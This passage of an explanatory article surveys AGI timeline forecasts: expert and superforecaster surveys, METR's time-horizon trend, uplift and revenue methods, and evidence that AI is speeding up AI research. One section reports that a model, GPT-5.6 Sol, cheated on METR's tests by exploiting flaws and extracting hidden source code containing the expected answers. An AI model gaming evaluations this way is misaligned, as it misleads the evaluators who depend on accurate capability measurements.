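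Leaders in AI safety know the subject well, but selection is even stronger among them, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of preparing for it. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. Of the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, about half gave a median date for AGI between 2032 and 2037.

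| Group | Date of forecast | Who takes part | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Invited specialists in four fields | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | – | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Anyone who wants to | 2029 | 2033 |
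| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | People at a summit on existential risk | – | 2032 to 2037 for about half of them |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Superforecasters who follow AI closely | about 2029 | – |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | People with strong forecasting records | about 2048 | – |

Within LEAP, forecasts differed much less between groups. Experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, and their medians were three years apart. Murphy and colleagues also found few significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in the first three waves. Much of the 17-year gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus users may therefore come from LEAP's stricter standard for office work and its requirement that a majority of panelists agree. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so their interest in AI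 probably explains some of the rest.

### Rewards for accuracy come too late

LEAP's prizes and Metaculus's rankings give people a reason to forecast carefully, but they work best on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus awards medals for accuracy over set periods, and long-running questions count toward medals that cover longer periods. A user who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2045 may wait two decades to find out how well they did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes the same problem for policy, where rigorous answers to the most relevant questions may take decades and could come too late to act on.

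The years before AGI arrives provide very little feedback on forecasts of when it will arrive. If one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance in each coming year and another gives it 1%, a year without AGI favors the second forecaster by only 99 to 95. Ten such years would favor the second by only about 1.5 to 1, even though the first gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving in that decade and the second about 10%.

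Murphy and colleagues therefore mix long-range questions with ones that resolve within months or a few years. They plan to identify the panelists who do best on the short-range questions and see what those people believe about the long-range ones. This is probably the best test available, but it assumes that skill at predicting next year carries over to predicting 2050, an assumption 80,000 Hours doubts.

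The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and subject experts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. These short-term results give no reason to prefer one group's AGI date to the other's.

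## What dates follow from extending measured trends?

If AI models keep improving at the rates of recent years, the best of them will reach the point between January 2027 and February 2028 where they succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month. That range comes from extending a line through past test results, so it depends less on opinion than the dates from surveys and panels do. It still depends on judgments about which years the line should cover, how reliable a model must be, and how far software test results apply to other work.

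### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts use the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable human times, experts estimate the length.
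2. The model tries each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success for every task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task. METR fits the other two numbers separately for each model. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon works out as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

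METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in that analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. The curve then gives the model a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 17% chance of completing a month-long one. METR's test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the month-long estimate is untested.

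The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

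The people METR timed also had no background knowledge of the projects. METR's two-hour tasks are therefore ones that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need far less time.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January.

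| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
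| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, so Mythos Preview has only a lower bound.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve fitted to those results crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure includes this correction, but the first four rows do not.

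The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which means that it takes about the same time to double however long it already is. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year:

- since 2019: 196 days, or growth of 3.6 times a year
- since 2023: 131 days, or 7 times a year
- since 2024: 89 days, or 17 times a year

The longest series has more data but includes years when progress was slower. The shortest is closer to current conditions, but a few unusual models can change it a lot. All three date from before the March correction, so they are probably slightly too short.

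The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, it was 165 days since 2023. Testing the same models on the new set reduced it to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

The doubling time is still more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.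 ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

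### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, one twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. That is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach a month. At 89 days per doubling, it would get there 338 days after February 2026, in January 2027.

The same calculation works for the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's was about 3 hours 6 minutes, so reaching 167 hours takes 5.75 doublings. In the table, these doublings start in March 2026.

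| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | April 2029 |

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. Using that figure would move the dates in the last column one to two and a half months earlier.

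The table understates how much requiring higher reliability delays the dates, because Mythos Preview is a newer and stronger model than Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.6's own 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, the dates would be November 2027, August 2028 and December 2029, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds between 10 and 22 months. Even then the model would fail one time in five, which is too often for much unsupervised work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

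No agreed task length counts as AGI. If the target were a working year instead of a month, every date would be 10 to 23 months later. The starting point is just as uncertain. The 131-day rate would have put one-month tasks in July 2026 if measured from the upper end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, and in November 2027 if measured from the lower end.

### A broader index shows a similar pace

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126. In September 2026 the highest scores were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before.

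No ECI score corresponds to AGI, so this trend can't give a date on its own. But Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's 131 days. That makes the middle row of the table a better guide than the other two, although the index and the horizon both rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

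The acceleration may be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three measures that are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted these areas. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well there because a program can check the result. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

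### Forecasting from computing power

Before anyone measured time horizons, the best-known calculation of this kind was based on compute, the processing power used to train AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its reference points included the computation a human brain does by adulthood, about 10^24 operations, and the computation all animal brains did during evolution, about 10^41.

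She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make each amount affordable, and weighted the results by how plausible she found each reference point. Her median was around 2050. But the largest amount was 10^17 times the smallest, so the date depended heavily on the weights.

Cotra, who now works at METR, starts from time horizons. For her January 2026 forecast, she extended the 2019–2025 trend, which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This method assumes that the tasks resemble the work that matters and that the trend will continue, but it avoids guessing how much computation intelligence takes.

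### Can the test still measure the best models?

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are still hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. According to METR's analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high as well. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

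Small groups of tasks also have a large influence on the estimate. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored well on a few of the removed machine-learning problems. METR found no sign that it had memorized them. Surprisingly, the horizon would also have been shorter, at nine hours, if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

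Critics raised similar problems earlier. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the results for 2025's best models rested on only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis partly answers the second objection, since a bias that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time. However, such a bias could still make the 12-hour figure, from which the extrapolation starts, wrong.

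Models have also begun to cheat often enough to change the result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the problem. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
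| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Sol could already do tasks longer than a working month if the last figure is right, but it was no better than Opus 4.6 had been in February if the first is. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR (2026) used five difficult tasks for its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model.

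### Do software tasks stand in for other work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2025 that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. METR largely agrees, calling human time "a very imperfect proxy", but replies that the measure still works on average, since success falls steadily as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, though at very different levels.

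Those levels matter for AGI because most definitions require AI to match people in nearly all intellectual work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An area where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. If AI improves at the same rate in both, it will reach a given task length in that area 1.6 to 3.6 years later than in software. If it improves more slowly there, the delay grows.

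METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Designing tests and scoring arguments are only two kinds of task, but they are closer to setting the direction of research than automatically scored programming exercises are.

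Even within software, models do worse on real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents (models that use software tools to do multi-step work) completed the company's own research tasks.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's test but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are weak evidence, because they are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours.

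Naam reaches a similar result from more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times too high, respectively. Part of this gap arises because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A task that METR would call three hours long might take a company's own researcher 20 minutes. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could explain.

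If the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, starts at 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach one month between January 2029 and October 2031, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used. Naam would expect later dates, because he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

### Will cost or compute slow the trend?

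METR's time horizon doesn't account for cost, which several definitions of AGI include. METR has therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster.

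Each further 1% gain cost about $2,500 in human labor. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But on this problem, additional spending on AI soon produced less improvement than the same money spent on human labor. A company could therefore have a model with a long time horizon and still find people cheaper for long projects.

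The trend itself may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January results, forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 9% to a company's total training compute if it starts at 1% of that total, but requires 5.5 times as much compute overall if it starts at half. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, also expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

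METR responded to forecasts of a slowdown by saying that its data had shown no sign of one. This is only weak evidence against Ord's forecast, because he did not expect the slowdown to start until 2027. Growth could instead speed up if AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI.

A return to the old pace would delay the nearer dates modestly. If the horizon doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that, one-month tasks at 80% success would arrive in April 2028 instead of August 2027. Milestones that need many more doublings would be delayed by years. All the milestones would be delayed by years if each doubling took much longer than 196 days, which could happen if companies can no longer afford to keep increasing their compute.

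## What if AI speeds up AI research?

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. But AI companies now use AI in their own research, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027. Other researchers doubt that the speed-up will last, or that it extends far beyond tasks whose results a computer can check. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

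### When does the feedback loop accelerate?

Companies improve AI partly by finding better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power. When AI helps with this search, companies find better algorithms sooner, and the resulting models can do more of the next round of research. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought describes an extreme version in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving today's biggest innovations, and a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or even millions of copies.

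Research may not keep accelerating after AI first speeds it up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions under which it would. The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. On one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

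Past progress makes further progress harder, because researchers find the easier ideas first. It also produces more capable models, which help with the search. The model combines these effects in one number:

*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*

- *a* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery, leaving aside any help from AI.
- *b* is the percentage by which the same rise improves the models' capabilities.
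- *c* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of discovery.

The number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If *E* is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage each year. Below 1 its growth slows, and above 1 it speeds up. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that AI's help (*b* × *c*) adds 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7:

| *E* | Growth rate after efficiency doubles once | Growth rate after it doubles ten times |
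|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87% of the original | 25% of the original |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 115% of the original | 4 times the original |

In the last row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. They point out that *E* can change, so a real acceleration could end long before then.

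In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, and studies of AI algorithms have found the same. Whether *E* exceeds 1 therefore depends on how much AI's help adds. Progress can still speed up for a while when *E* is below 1, because companies keep adding researchers and compute. The economists call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions.

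They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain in a METR (2026) research note that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without people.

### What could hold research back?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company with a million automated researchers but no spare chips would accumulate untested ideas. Running those researchers and training the final model also take chips. A shortage of good training data could slow progress too. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithms have historically improved while computing power was growing, and that this growth could slow for lack of electricity or money.

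People may still have to do some steps, especially judging which ideas are worth testing. The Decoder reports that in METR's trial on speeding up the training of a small language model, experienced contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An AI that proposed many more ideas without better judgment would mostly add to the failures.

For these reasons, a large gain in one kind of work can produce a small gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. For example, if faster engineering made algorithms improve 25% faster, and algorithms made up 70% of progress, overall progress would be 17.5%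 faster.

### AI 2027 is a scenario

The best-known account of the loop is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It imagines an American company whose coding agents speed up research, leading to stronger models and then to better coding agents. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027, then the best AI researchers, and by the end of the year it far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

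The year in the title is close to the one the authors thought most likely, though many readers took it as a forecast, and Observer calls 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment". The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers, about three years later than in the story.

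### Forecasting from uplift

The AI Futures Project now forecasts the automated coder, its milestone for AI that replaces an AI company's programmers, mainly from uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so 1x means AI makes no difference and 2x means the work goes twice as fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds, grows exponentially.

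After *t* months,

uplift − 1 = (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u* is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time in months. If the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, it arrives after

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put *u* at 2x, *d* at five months and *U* at 20x. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the middle of August 2026, when the update came out, gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

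| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months to the automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.04x today would delay the result by about 23 months, and 4x would advance it by about eight. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 4x is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey in April 2026. The forecast is much less sensitive to the target, which helps because nobody has seen an automated coder.

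The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had raised the later figure. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but if their exaggeration grows, the estimated doubling time will be too short.

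The group's full model also simulates growth in compute and the effect of AI on research, and it doesn't assume the 20x target. Kokotajlo chose 20x because the full model's median is 32x and he expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

### The revenue method

The same update also uses revenue to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecast then starts from a guess at how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder, and estimates when the curve will reach that revenue.

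Suppose revenue had to grow 15-fold. That would take 14 months if revenue grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The authors expect slower growth and assume five to seven times a year. At six times a year, it would take 18 months. It would take 30 months at three times a year, which is close to OpenAI's usual rate, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

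Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but a company's revenue can also rise because it uses more of its chips to serve customers or raises its prices. The revenue level that corresponds to an automated coder is also a guess, and the authors give this method less weight than uplift.

Kokotajlo found it striking that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but could have been biased toward their existing views.

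### How the medians moved in 2026

In its April update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount from mid-2032, which implies a date around the end of 2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

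In August the medians moved only slightly earlier. The forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the dates later. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### How much does AI speed up research now?

In its developer trials, METR decided at random whether programmers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Later trials, covered in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), pointed to a speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. This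 problem gets worse as AI improves.

Most other figures are self-reported. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been. Value also differs from speed, since someone might use AI to do extra work of little importance.

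Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" less than 1% of that work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Leading means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude either led or collaborated with people on over 90% of the work. These figures are self-reported too, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Claude's share of the work is also a poor measure of research speed, because the tasks left to people may be the ones that limit the pace.

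Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than 2x. A private version of its risk report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

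### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The review accompanied a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

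The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The result depends on how METR analyzed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4x. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was.

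METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company.

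METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, having changed its mind several times as more data came in. It also found that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

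Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic but depends on the company for access, and critics raise this concern in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can partly assess the 1.9x figure, but they have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks.

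### The forecasts after METR's report

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone, which is harder than the automated coder, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

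They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Other people who take the prospect seriously made smaller changes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extension of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates depend on a trend in self-reported data holding even for the hardest tasks.

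### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the uplift that engineers reported, they put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9% per point. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research 2.4 times as productive, less than the roughly four times needed to sustain the loop.

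If engineers overestimate their uplift, the true figure is lower than 9%. But the economists found that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed doesn't establish whether such an acceleration has begun, because the company's inputs were not fixed during that year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without any growth in compute.

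Naam objects that forecasts built on benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on those companies' own work. Between June and October, the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implies, so he thinks the forecasts are becoming less accurate. OpenAI reported these figures itself, but they measure the kind of work AI would have to do to speed up AI research.

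METR's and Naam's findings can both be true. METR studied Anthropic, which hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and its 1.9x figure comes from tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could become very good at raising benchmark scores without improving as much at other valuable work. An assistant that often fails can still save researchers a lot of time if they can spot its mistakes quickly. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers in 2027 than against AI speeding them up today.

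Even fully automated AI research would not by itself be AGI. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus argued that an earlier Anthropic report had shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. Supporters of the feedback-loop argument expect automated researchers to find those ideas. METR found that AI mainly assists human researchers, so its report can't show which side is right.

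Cunningham and colleagues list useful data that companies could safely publish: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of its pace.

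## Why do company leaders and sceptics give such different dates?

The heads of three leading AI companies have named dates between 2027 and 2029, either for human-level AI or for AI that can do their own researchers' work. Sceptics seldom name a year. They argue that today's methods lack abilities AGI needs, and that more computing power alone won't supply them. Some of the difference arises because people are predicting different things. The rest comes mostly from disagreement about how fast the missing abilities will arrive, and whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else.

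### Who has predicted what?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In the same month Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no year for it. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* links his remark to the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

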